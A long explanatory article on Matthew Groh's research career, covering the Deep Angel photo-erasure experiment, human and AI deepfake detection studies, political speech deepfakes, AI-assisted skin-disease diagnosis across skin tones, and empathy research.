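# Matthew Groh's career and research, from the MIT Media Lab to Northwestern Kellogg

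## Groh's start at MIT and the Deep Angel experiment, 2018–2019

Matthew Groh is a computational social scientist who studies human behaviour using large data sets and online experiments. He is an assistant professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where his group, the Human-AI Collaboration Lab, builds AI systems and tests whether they make people better at hard problems. Much of his research is on tasks that both people and machines get wrong, such as spotting a faked video or diagnosing a skin disease.

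Groh studied economics at Middlebury College, with minors in mathematics and Arabic, and graduated in 2010, according to his Kellogg School of Management profile. He earned a master's degree in media arts and sciences at MIT in 2019 and a doctorate in the same field in 2023. He joined Kellogg that year, and since 2024 he has also held a courtesy appointment in Northwestern's computer science department.

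Groh worked in two groups at the MIT Media Lab. His work on fakes started with Deep Angel, a 2018 website that came out of Iyad Rahwan's Scalable Cooperation group. Rahwan supervised Groh's master's thesis about the project. Groh later worked in Rosalind Picard's Affective Computing group, and the Dana Center introduced him as a doctoral candidate there in *In Conversation*.

Deep Angel let visitors supply a photograph, choose a kind of object, and get back the same scene without it. The results fit a broad definition of *deepfake*, which covers any video, audio or image that a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) has altered or made so that it passes as a real recording. Many deepfakes contain *artifacts*, visible flaws such as a warped object or an impossible shadow, and much of the skill of detecting deepfakes lies in noticing them. A good judge must also avoid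 *false positives*, which are real pictures mistaken for fakes, because someone who calls every picture fake will catch every fake without being able to tell which pictures are real.

### A website, a thesis and some art

The site opened to the public on August 27, 2018. That day, Product Hunt recommended it for cleaning up vacation pictures in *Delete your family using Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but Groh called it a "speculative design piece" in the site's *Deep Angel* discussion. He found it "a bit scary" that the user only had to provide a photograph and name an object. Adobe's comparable tool, Cloak, still required the user to mark the region by hand, and without that step one person can alter pictures in bulk.

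Iyad Rahwan's website lists the *Deep Angel* team as Groh, Ziv Epstein, Manuel Cebrian, Nick Obradovich, Joyce Feng and Rahwan. The journalist Mark Wilson described Groh as the project's leader in *MIT's new tool erases anything (or anyone) from old photos*. All the team members except Feng co-wrote the resulting research article, *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, which first appeared as a preprint (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2019). They placed the system in the long political tradition of *damnatio memoriae*, the removal of a person from official accounts. Their modern example is the photograph from which Nikolai Yezhov was removed after Stalin ordered his execution. Such retouching once took skill and a lot of time.

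Deep Angel is named after Paul Klee's monoprint *Angelus Novus*. The critic Walter Benjamin saw the angel in it as the angel of history, aware of the damage behind apparent progress but unable to warn anyone. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Deep Angel* page, the team intended the photographs with objects erased as the warning that the angel could not give.

Groh's master's thesis, *The aesthetics of absence* (2019), describes a "four-part intervention". The first part explores the *via negativa*, the religious tradition of approaching the divine by saying what it is not. The other parts are, in order, an AI system, a randomized experiment and art. Groh started from the premise that some aspects of humanity cannot be studied empirically, though the thesis also includes more than 200,000 data points. The art included *The Broken Flaneur*, a short film in which the system removes the central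 objects from scenes. AI Art Online's entry on Groh, Epstein, Cebrian and Rahwan gives the purpose as reawakening curiosity and care for the world. The team also trained a model in reverse, with erased pictures as input and the originals as the target. It could not restore the missing objects, but it produced resemblances of them.

### How the system erased an object

Take a photograph of a boat at sea. Deep Angel handled it with three neural networks.

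1. The *object mask generator* finds the boat and outlines it. The team began with an existing network for this job, Mask R-CNN, trained on a public collection of photographs called MS-COCO, and their version covered 60 kinds of object.
2. The system cuts out the pixels inside the outline, which leaves a boat-shaped hole.
3. The *inpainter* fills the hole with invented water. It relies on the rest of the picture and on what it has learned about scenery from Places 2, a very large collection of photographs of places.
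4. The *discriminator* judges whether the filled picture looks real. Its verdict matters during training, when it practises telling untouched photographs from filled ones while the inpainter practises getting past it.

A pair of networks that improve by competing in this way is a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN.

Deep Angel tended to fill the hole with the average colour of the surrounding area if the object was very large or at the edge of the frame, or if the background was unlike anything in the training pictures. This left a ghostly smear, which the team called "mean collapse". Convincing erasures were fairly rare, by the team's own account, and needed a small object against a natural, uncluttered background, so most of the fakes in the experiment were not very good.

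### The experiment

On another page of the site, "Detect Fakes", visitors saw two pictures and tried to pick the one from which Deep Angel had removed something. The altered picture came from 440 that users had agreed to share, and the unaltered one from 5,008 MS-COCO photographs. As soon as visitors chose, the site showed them the answer and offered another pair.

The site chose pictures at random, which made it possible to draw conclusions about cause. A given picture was as likely to come up first as tenth, so hard and easy pictures tended to balance out across positions, and a rise in scores had to come from the players rather than from easier pictures later on. Average scores could still rise if weaker players quit early, so Groh and his co-authors followed the same players from their first picture to their tenth.

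Between August 2018 and May 2019, the site collected 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses. Accuracy averaged 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Half of the participants made eight guesses or fewer. Among the 7,576 who made at least ten, accuracy rose from 78% on the first image to 88% on the tenth, then levelled off. Participants took an average of 74 seconds to get through ten images.

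To separate learning from differences between pictures and between people, Groh and colleagues fitted this equation:

yᵢⱼ = αXᵢⱼ + β log(Tᵢⱼ) + μᵢ + νⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if participant j got manipulated image i right and 0 if not, and Tᵢⱼ is the image's position in that participant's sequence, counting from 1. The term μᵢ accounts for how easy image i is for everybody, and νⱼ for how good participant j is in general. X stands for other measured characteristics, ε is the error term, and β is the effect of exposure. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so going from one image to two counts as much as going from five to ten.

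Using all the guesses, they estimated β at 0.0261. They do not state the base of the logarithm, but the natural logarithm fits their other results. It rises from 0 for the first image to about 2.303 for the tenth, so the equation predicts a gain of 0.0261 × 2.303 ≈ 0.060, or 6 percentage points, between the two.

That is well below the ten points in the raw scores, probably because the curve also has to fit thousands of guesses far beyond the tenth, where accuracy had stopped rising, and this lowers the slope. A second model estimates the gain at each position separately, without assuming a shape for the curve.

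| Image | Gain since the first image, estimated position by position | Gain the logarithmic curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 3rd | 6.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 5th | 8.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 10th | 10.3 points | 6.0 points |

Groh and colleagues summarized this as an improvement of one point for each of the first ten guesses. That is correct as an average, but half of the gain had come by the second image. Perhaps people learn a lot from seeing a single smear where a person used to be, or perhaps many visitors spent the first round working out what the question meant. The results are consistent with both explanations, and if the second is right, part of the ten-point gain has little to do with detecting fakes.

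It is also unclear which fakes taught people the most. The journal version, *Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), lists among its key insights that people improve more after subtle manipulations than after blatant ones. The evidence for this is thin. People improved faster on pictures with low entropy (roughly, visually simple ones), but the result was only marginally significant. They improved *more slowly* on pictures with a small erased area, which is surely the subtler kind of manipulation. Both comparisons also measure which pictures became easier to spot, while the claim is about which ones people learned from. In a more direct test, the quality of one fake had no overall relationship with success on the next. However, people who had just fallen for a high-quality fake did better on the next picture the longer they took, by about 0.3 points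 a second.

Phone users learned faster than computer users, which Groh and his coauthors tentatively attributed to the ease of zooming in on a phone. But phone users also started about 7.5 points behind and had made up about 6 of those points by the tenth image, so they may have learned faster because they had more room to improve.

### Should companies hold back their models?

The thesis presented the experiment as a test of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a technology that might do serious harm should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe. AI companies were then starting to apply this principle. Google let anyone try its image generator BigGAN in 2018 but withheld the discriminator, and OpenAI released only a cut-down version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible long stories. Groh and colleagues argued that this could backfire. If exposure to fakes can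 "vaccinate" people against later ones, restricting the spread of such research may leave society unprepared. By 2021 they had replaced "vaccinate" with the milder "prepare" but kept the same conclusion.

Some of the experiment's weaknesses do little to weaken its evidence of learning. Groh and his co-authors counted each IP address as one person, which is certainly wrong in some cases, since families and offices share connections and people move between devices. But a newcomer on a shared connection would lower the later scores, and a practised player on a new connection would raise the first-image scores, so both errors make learning look smaller than it was. The participants were also self-selected, since they had been curious enough to seek out an MIT art project about erased photographs. This does not create a false learning curve, because the analysis compares each participant with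 their own earlier performance. However, the curve describes keen volunteers, and nobody knows how less interested people would do.

The choice of pictures is a bigger worry. Every altered photograph came from the site's users and every unaltered one from MS-COCO, so visitors could have improved partly by learning what the two collections looked like. All the fakes also came from a single system, with characteristic artifacts that Groh and his coauthors say people can learn to detect. Learning to spot Deep Angel's smears may not help someone detect a swapped face or a cloned voice.

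Participants knew that they were looking for a fake and had to pick one of two pictures, so the test could not show whether they were becoming more discerning or just more suspicious. In a social media feed, where nobody tells people to look for fakes and most pictures may be real, suspicion leads people to mistake real pictures for fakes. Groh and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that their findings needed testing in feeds, with other generators and with less attentive people. Groh later taught a short course called "Make A Fake" for the MIT Museum, hoping to show that people might not need to be so scared of misinformation, but he told the Dana Center that a retired hotel manager came out of it much more afraid than before.

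The experiment's most serious gap is that it had no comparison group that saw fakes without learning which they were. The site randomized the pictures, but every participant learned the right answer after every guess, so the results cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of correction. (Groh returned to the effects of training in studies from 2024 on.) Groh and his coauthors suggested that news coverage of fake videos, such as those of Nancy Pelosi and Mark Zuckerberg, gives the whole public a kind of feedback. It may, but reading that a famous video was fake is very different from having one's own guesses corrected instantly, ten times in 74 seconds.

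Feedback of this kind also probably doesn't require releasing a model. The Detect Fakes page used 440 finished pictures and a record of which ones were fake. Google or OpenAI could have published a similar quiz without releasing the generator.

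## Doctoral research on deepfake videos and political speeches, 2019–2023

Groh did his doctorate with Rosalind Picard, whose Media Lab group works on *affective computing*, the study of computing that recognises, responds to or influences emotion. Deep Angel had tested whether people could spot that objects were missing from photographs. Groh now tested whether they could spot faked faces and voices, and he gave an AI detector the same test.

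In his June 2023 dissertation, *The Science and Art of Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Groh asked when, where, why and how people and an AI system do better together than either would alone, and when they fail to. He studied this question in spotting deepfakes, diagnosing skin disease and playing the word game Wordle. Picard was his advisor. MIT Media Lab's *Matt Groh Dissertation Defense* lists two other committee members, the psychologist Chaz Firestone and David Rand, a professor of management science and of brain and cognitive sciences.

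Groh observed that algorithms that appear to beat experts still fail in systematic and surprising ways when deployed, whereas people adapt well to new contexts. His dissertation offers a framework for when and where a joint human-algorithm system should rely on the person, and methods for adding more context to applied machine learning. His own deepfake data showed the kind of failure he had in mind, in which a model does well on a benchmark but badly on slightly different material.

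### The contest winner against 15,016 people

The detector came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with $1 million in prizes, which the Partnership on AI ran with Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and others in 2019 and 2020. The contest's videos are ten-second clips of unknown people saying uncontroversial things in nondescript places, some with the face altered. The winning model, out of 2,116 entries, finds the faces in a sample of still frames and estimates the probability that the video is fake.

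The contest rules banned human help, so the contest did not show how well people would do on such clips, with or without the model. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein, Firestone and Picard tested this with 15,016 people on the Detect Fakes website.

In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors saw a deepfake next to the real video it was made from and tried to pick the fake. Groh put their average accuracy at about 80% in Scientific American's *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?* Of the 882 people who judged at least ten pairs, 82% beat the winning model's contest score of 65%.

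That comparison favors the people. The 56 pairs came from the contest's training videos because the organizers had not yet released the test videos, so the model's 65% score was on different clips. The model also judged clips one at a time, which is harder than judging pairs, as the people did. In the textbook model of such tests, an unbiased judge gets a share Φ(d′/2) of single videos right and Φ(d′/√2) of pairs, where d′ measures how different real and fake videos look to that judge and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 65% on single videos implies a d′ of about 0.77, which corresponds to about 71% on pairs.

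For the second, fairer experiment, Groh and colleagues drew 50 videos at random from the contest's test set, half of them fake, and showed them one at a time. Participants rated each video on a slider that ran from completely confident it was a deepfake to completely confident it was not. The team recruited 304 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and another 9,188 found the site themselves.

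| Who judged the 50 videos | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recruits, individually | 66% |
| Visitors, individually | 69% |
| Recruits, after seeing the model's estimate | 73% |
| Crowd judgment of recruits | 76% |
| Crowd judgment of visitors | 80% |
| The winning model | 80% |
| Crowd judgment of visitors who saw at least ten videos | 86% |

A *crowd judgment* is the average of many people's separate answers about one video. Crowd judgments by ordinary people matched the accuracy of the best detector of 2020, but most individuals did worse than the detector. Recruits recognised 75% of the real videos, about as many as the detector did, but only 57% of the deepfakes, compared with the detector's 84%.

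Individually, 13% of recruits beat the model, as did 27% of the visitors who saw at least ten videos and 37% of those who saw fewer. Luck probably explains much of the last figure, since a visitor who watched one video and guessed right scored 100%.

Unlike Deep Angel's players, these participants did not improve with practice. Recruits did, however, become more likely to call any video a deepfake, by 0.9% with each video they watched. By the last of their 20 videos, they were about 18% better at identifying deepfakes and 18% worse at identifying real videos. Deep Angel's two-picture test could not have detected this shift.

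### Which videos the model's scores refer to

Later papers quote different accuracies for the winning model because the figures come from different sets of videos. The model scored 65% in the contest, on all 4,000 test videos, and 80% on the 50 that Groh's team drew from them. Those 50 were unusually easy for it. A model that is right 65% of the time would score at least 80% on only about one in fifty random draws of 50 videos.

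In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report 78% accuracy for the model on 54 videos. These are almost certainly the 50 videos plus four clips of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un that Groh's team added, two real and two fake. The model misclassified both fakes. If it classified both real clips correctly, its overall score was 42 out of 54, or 78%.

A table in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) lists the model's score as 65%, next to 66% for people alone and 73% for people with the model's help, which makes the combination look better than either one alone. On the videos those people watched, however, the model scored 80%, 7 points higher than the people who had access to its estimates.

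The abstract of the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) also reports that people with access to the model's prediction are more accurate than people or the model alone. This is true of the crowd, since the average of people's revised answers beat both the model and the unaided crowd at any given rate of false positives. The claim doesn't hold for the typical individual, who would have done better by copying the model.

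### What people did with the model's answer

Participants gave their own answer before seeing the model's estimate, and could then revise it. They did so in 24% of trials, and in half of those they crossed the midpoint between "real" and "fake". Accuracy rose by an average of 10.4 points on the 40 videos that the model got right, and fell by 2.7 points on the ten where it was wrong or undecided. The largest drop among those ten was 18 points, on a very blurry deepfake that the model gave a 28% chance of being fake.

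The model's predictions reduced accuracy more on the deepfakes of the two leaders. It put the chance of fakery at 2% for Kim and 8% for Putin. After recruits saw these predictions, their accuracy fell from 56% to 34% on the Kim video and from 70% to 55% on the Putin video. Groh and colleagues suggested that the model failed because it had been trained on swapped faces, while these two videos had altered lip movements. Unlike the model, people could also consider whether Putin or Kim would be speaking English. The team wanted a sample larger than two videos before drawing conclusions about political deepfakes.

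An alternative is to keep the person and the model apart. Berger and colleagues tried this on Groh's data and nine other datasets, using a procedure called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, that is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

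pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong. In both, the tie-breaker must be right for the decision to be correct. Groh's figures for the 50 videos, p = 0.66 and q = 0.80, give an accuracy of 79%. That is 6 percentage points better than people did with advice, but no better than the model alone. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because people tend to misjudge the same hard videos.

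The procedure beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. Berger and colleagues attributed the advantage mainly to people's stubbornness. When a person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker chose it 71% of the time.

The procedure is a disadvantage when the AI is wrong. People who had seen incorrect advice that contradicted them rejected it in 80% of cases, while tie-breakers went against the AI in only 47%. The procedure would not have helped with the Kim deepfake, for instance, which the model got wrong. Both people would have had to be right, and with 56% of recruits right unaided, that would happen about 31% of the time, compared with the 34% of recruits who were right after seeing the model's advice.

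*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same team, compared the procedure with a majority vote of three people on six datasets, one of them on deepfake videos. The procedure was up to 10 points more accurate and cut costs by 28–44%. According to the team's analysis, it helps most when people and AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Groh's team had found a similar pattern. The crowds of recruits and visitors were right on eight videos that the model missed or could not decide, and the model was right on at least five that the crowd missed.

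### Do people spot fakes by reading faces?

People normally take in a face as a whole, and they recognise faces less well when the picture is upside down or its parts don't line up. Groh and colleagues tested whether this ability also helps people detect deepfakes. They showed some videos upside down, some with the face split horizontally and misaligned, and some with a black bar over the eyes. Each change lowered recruits' accuracy by between 4 and 6 points, and visitors' by between 4 and 7. The model's accuracy fell by 12 points on the upside-down videos and did not change measurably on the others.

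The team concluded that specialized face perception partly explains how people detect deepfakes. The misaligned faces are the best evidence for this, since a bar over the eyes also hides part of the picture. The results for upside-down videos are harder to interpret. Turning the videos upside down made recruits 9 points worse at recognising real ones but had no detectable effect on deepfakes, so perhaps an upside-down face just looks wrong. In the much larger group of visitors, accuracy fell by 8 points on real videos and 3 points on deepfakes.

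The researchers also made some recruits angry before the test. These people were 5.2 points worse at recognising real videos, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The team had tried to stir emotions in the first experiment too, but this did not change how people said they felt, and the team drew no firm conclusion about emotion.

### People and detectors in 2026

People have kept their place in newer comparisons on video. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, came close to repeating Groh's test, with 1,901 students and 70 clips from the same contest's collection. The students were right 63% of the time, on 75% of the real videos and 50% of the deepfakes, which is much like Groh's recruits. The better of two older detectors managed 49%. Neither detector had trained on the contest's videos, so this is further evidence that detectors travel badly. (On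 still images of faces the result was the reverse, with people near chance and the better detector at 97%.)

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On a standard benchmark, the average person scored 74% and the average detector 61%. On home videos that volunteers recorded themselves, people scored 78% and detectors 54%, barely better than guessing.

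The average detector is a weak basis for comparison, since nobody would choose to deploy it. When Postiglione and colleagues pooled the detectors' answers, accuracy on the benchmark was 87%, close to the human crowd's 89%, and combining the detectors with the crowd raised it to 94%. On the home videos, the pooled detectors were only 61% accurate, compared with 93% for the crowd. Adding them to the crowd did not raise its accuracy on these videos, but it did remove the few errors the crowd had made with high confidence.

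In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026) found that 89 participants performed at chance (50.5%) when they saw only facial movement. Points on the face appeared as dots moving on a black background, without skin, texture or any visual artifacts. The result suggests that people can't detect deepfakes well from facial movement alone. It doesn't show how well they do on ordinary video, so it doesn't contradict findings from ordinary video.

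The 51% in *Diverse Misinformation* is more troubling, because those participants watched ordinary clips from the contest. But nobody had told them to look for deepfakes, whereas Groh's participants knew that half the videos were fake, which may account for much of the 15-point difference.

### Political speeches

The contest clips were deliberately dull, so people had only the picture to judge by. A fake political speech also has words, which may or may not sound like the politician. Groh and Aruna Sankaranarayanan, who contributed equally, studied such speeches with Nikhil Singh, Dong Young Kim, Andrew Lippman and Picard. They posted a preprint in 2022, and *Nature Communications* published the final version, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, in 2024. It reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, plus 41,313 visitors who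 took the first experiment on the website.

The first experiment tested the common view that people trust video more than text, which would make a fake video more dangerous than a fake quotation. It used 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. The site randomly showed each speech as a transcript, an audio recording, a silent video or a full video, with or without subtitles.

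| Format | 501 recruits | 41,313 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% (with or without subtitles) |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% (with or without subtitles) |
| Audio, with or without subtitles | 81% | 74% |
| Video with sound and subtitles | 85% | 82% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% |

Video helped people judge both real and fabricated speeches more accurately. When they had only the words, they could hardly tell which speeches were real, and visitors did worse than chance, perhaps because some of the invented lines sounded more like the two presidents than the real ones did. Groh and colleagues concluded that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

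This helps only when fakes sound or look wrong. The first set of fakes used voice actors. For the second experiment, with 302 people, the team remade the fakes with the best algorithms of 2023 and produced two versions of each, one with an actor's voice and one with a synthetic voice modelled on the president's. People caught 83% of the deepfakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one. The third experiment used only synthetic voices, and people were 6 points more accurate with audio than with transcripts, compared with 24 points in the first. The designs differed in other ways (the first experiment gave people the answer after each speech), but the better voices probably account for much of the drop.

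The third experiment, with 1,006 people, also varied how common the fakes were. Some participants got 4 fabricated speeches out of 20 and others got 16, without knowing the number. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. However, the people who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, so they were less likely to call a given speech fake. In the preprint, the team suggested that people do not expect fakes to be so common.

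A fourth experiment, with 206 people, paired real footage with either the president's own voice or an actor's. Participants attributed the voice to an actor 55% of the time when they only heard it, and 45% of the time when they also saw the video. The real footage made a false voice more believable, which is a warning about fakes with flawless visuals.

In the last experiment, the researchers showed 200 people ten speeches each and asked them to write what came to mind, without mentioning fakes. People voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones. For audio the figures were 13% and 8.6%, and for transcripts 7.3% and 4.8%. Video was again the easiest format in which to notice a fake, but people expressed no doubt about roughly two thirds of the deepfake videos of presidents.

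## Medical diagnosis, empathy and the move to Kellogg, 2021–2026

Medicine, unlike deepfake detection, has many experts, and their mistakes can harm patients. Groh's doctoral research on skin disease tested medical experts.

Part of this work was auditing the photographs that diagnostic systems learn from. Doctors record skin tone on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer AI diagnosis, describes type I as very light skin that always burns and type VI as deeply pigmented skin that never burns. Redness is a main sign of several skin problems, but on types V and VI it often looks purple, brown or grey, so a model trained mostly on light skin can miss it.

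Auditors label each picture by skin tone, count the pictures of each tone, and compare how often an algorithm gets them wrong. Other researchers had automated the labelling in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019), using a number calculated from the skin's colour in each picture. They found too few images of darker skin in both benchmark collections they examined. In 2022, Groh, Caleb Harris, Roxana Daneshjou, Omar Badri and Arash Koochek published a paper on skin-tone labels from experts, crowds and an algorithm. Groh's dissertation includes two audits for systematic errors in the best algorithms of the time.

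An audit tests the algorithm by itself, so it cannot show whether doctors have the same weakness or what happens when they take the algorithm's advice.

### Doctors with an AI assistant

Groh, Badri and colleagues tested both in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2024. The other authors were Daneshjou, Koochek, Harris, Luis Soenksen, P. Murali Doraiswamy and Picard. The participants were 389 board-certified dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians and 270 other doctors, from 39 countries.

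The doctors diagnosed photographs from a set of 364, spread almost evenly across skin tones. The set covered 46 diseases, but 78% of the photographs showed one of just eight, including Lyme disease, atopic dermatitis (eczema) and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and potentially fatal cancer. For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three diagnoses without knowing which diseases might come up. If the AI suggested a different diagnosis, the doctor could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it. The site then showed the correct answer.

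The team randomly assigned each doctor one of two AI systems. One was a real neural network that was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. The other was the same network with most of its mistakes secretly corrected, which made it 84% accurate. It stood in for future systems. These are the results for the eight main diseases with the real network:

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
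|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, alone | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Any of three diagnoses correct, alone | 37% | 17% |
| Any diagnosis correct, including an AI suggestion the doctor added | 60% | 47% |

Groh and colleagues reported relative gains of 33% and 69% in the accuracy of the leading diagnosis, which amount to nine percentage points for both groups. The larger gains in the bottom row did not come from allowing a fourth guess, since the figures were still 59% and 46% when the team counted the AI's suggestion in place of the doctor's third diagnosis. With the corrected AI, primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses were four percentage points more accurate than those of dermatologists working alone.

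The network only had to choose between nine categories (the eight diseases and "other"), while the doctors' text box offered 445 diagnoses. Its 47% is therefore weak evidence that even dermatologists would have done better by copying it, as most people would have in the deepfake experiment.

When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of both groups' leading diagnoses fell by 1.2 points, which was not a significant change. The page layout had a much larger effect. For some doctors, the team moved the button that made the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom. This lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary-care physicians, about as much as the AI's suggestions had raised it.

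Without AI, the doctors were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. The gap was much wider for some diseases. Dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 18 points less accurate on dark skin for atopic dermatitis and 20 points less accurate for Lyme disease, whose bull's-eye rash is red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. Dermatologists were also less likely to order a biopsy for the lymphoma on dark skin. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

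The real network widened the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by five points. The network itself was about equally accurate on all skin tones, so an audit of it alone would not have revealed this effect. The team estimated that its advice helped these physicians on both light and dark skin, but less on dark skin. They found no significant widening among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggested that the AI prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about what to rule out on dark skin.

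The study's main limitation is that the doctors had only a single photograph. In a clinic they could change the lighting, ask about symptoms and take a history. Not being able to do so probably helps explain why even dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses only 38% of the time. The accuracy gap between skin tones may also be different in a clinic.

### When the AI gives reasons

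The AI in that experiment named a disease without explaining why. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations. Orson Xu of Columbia University led the study, and Groh was one of its 24 authors, along with Badri, Daneshjou and Soenksen. *Nature Medicine* published it under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

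In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical background judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of the 12 for each person. With its help, average accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, still below the AI's 83%. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar pictures, or an explanation written by a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model, trained on text, that can hold a conversation and assess writing.

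| What accompanied the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Explanation by an LLM | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right, so their overall value depends on how often it is right. Compared with no explanation, a written one adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong. Assuming people would respond to a less accurate AI in the same way, written explanations therefore help overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment, they came out about three points ahead, though the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

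In the second experiment, 153 primary-care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease themselves. The AI raised the accuracy of their leading diagnosis from 11.5% to about 33%, and its mistakes had almost no effect on them. Xu and colleagues credited the physicians' expertise, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose at 11.5%, whereas the public started at 70%. Better evidence for the role of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The share who were right only when the AI was right was about seven points higher among students than among physicians.

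However, when physicians saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who deferred completely to the AI rose by 19 percentage points. Adam Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes one remedy, which is to make users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

This time, AI help narrowed the gap between light and dark skin, from 3.3 to 1.7 points among the public and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2024 result to the accuracy of the physicians' AI, which was about 79%, up from 47%. That is plausible, but the physicians' initial gap was only marginally significant, so the evidence that it narrowed is weak. The findings about explanations may also be specific to the LLM, GPT-4V, and to a prompt that may have made it sound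 confident.

### The move to Kellogg

Groh joined Kellogg's Management and Organizations department in 2023. The Human-AI Collaboration Lab is based across Kellogg, the computer science department and the Northwestern Institute on Complex Systems. His Northwestern collaborators include Aakriti Kumar and Nalin Poungpeth, who are the first two authors on both empathy papers below, and the researchers who worked with him on AI-generated images.

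The lab's funders include the Department of Defense, VeryAI, Kellogg, Northwestern Medicine and Kellogg Healthcare Research, and the Indian School of Business. John Chiminski and Robert Pozen have also given money.

Groh's courses are mainly about what people and machines are each good at. According to Kellogg, his introductory course for managers presents AI as a modern equivalent of fire, and students look at where it "fails spectacularly" as well as where it is useful. In the more advanced Human and Machine Intelligence, students learn when human judgment is essential and how to design teams of people and machines that outperform either alone. The average participant in the deepfake and melanoma experiments did not meet that standard, even with AI help.

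### Anger, Wordle and a polar bear

Groh's research on empathy began in Picard's group. In *Computational Empathy Counteracts the Negative Effects of Anger on Creative Problem Solving* (2022), Groh, Craig Ferguson, Robert Lewis and Picard studied how people played the word-guessing game Wordle. They randomly assigned 1,006 people to either a procedure meant to make them angry or a neutral one, and to either an empathic or a non-empathic virtual agent, which appeared as a polar bear. The empathic bear mirrored the player's emotion and took their perspective.

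This design produces four groups. Comparing angry and neutral players who had the ordinary bear shows how much anger hurts performance, and comparing the two bears among angry players shows how much empathy reduces that harm. Anger made people worse at the game, and the empathic bear counteracted the effect. But the bear used mirroring and perspective-taking together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped, and one word game is a narrow test of creative problem solving.

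### Can an LLM judge empathy?

The later studies concern empathy in written conversation, which is hard to score because even experts disagree about it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2026 (Northwestern University, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications*).

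Researchers often treat the experts' median score as the truth and count how often a model matches it exactly. On a seven-point scale, this penalizes a model as much for answering 5 instead of 6 as for answering 1. It also hides the fact that the experts may not match each other. Kumar and colleagues instead measured how well the experts agreed among themselves, and used that as the benchmark for everyone else. Their main measure was weighted kappa:

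κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of conversations that one judge scored i and the other scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each score. The weight w makes a disagreement of two points count four times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

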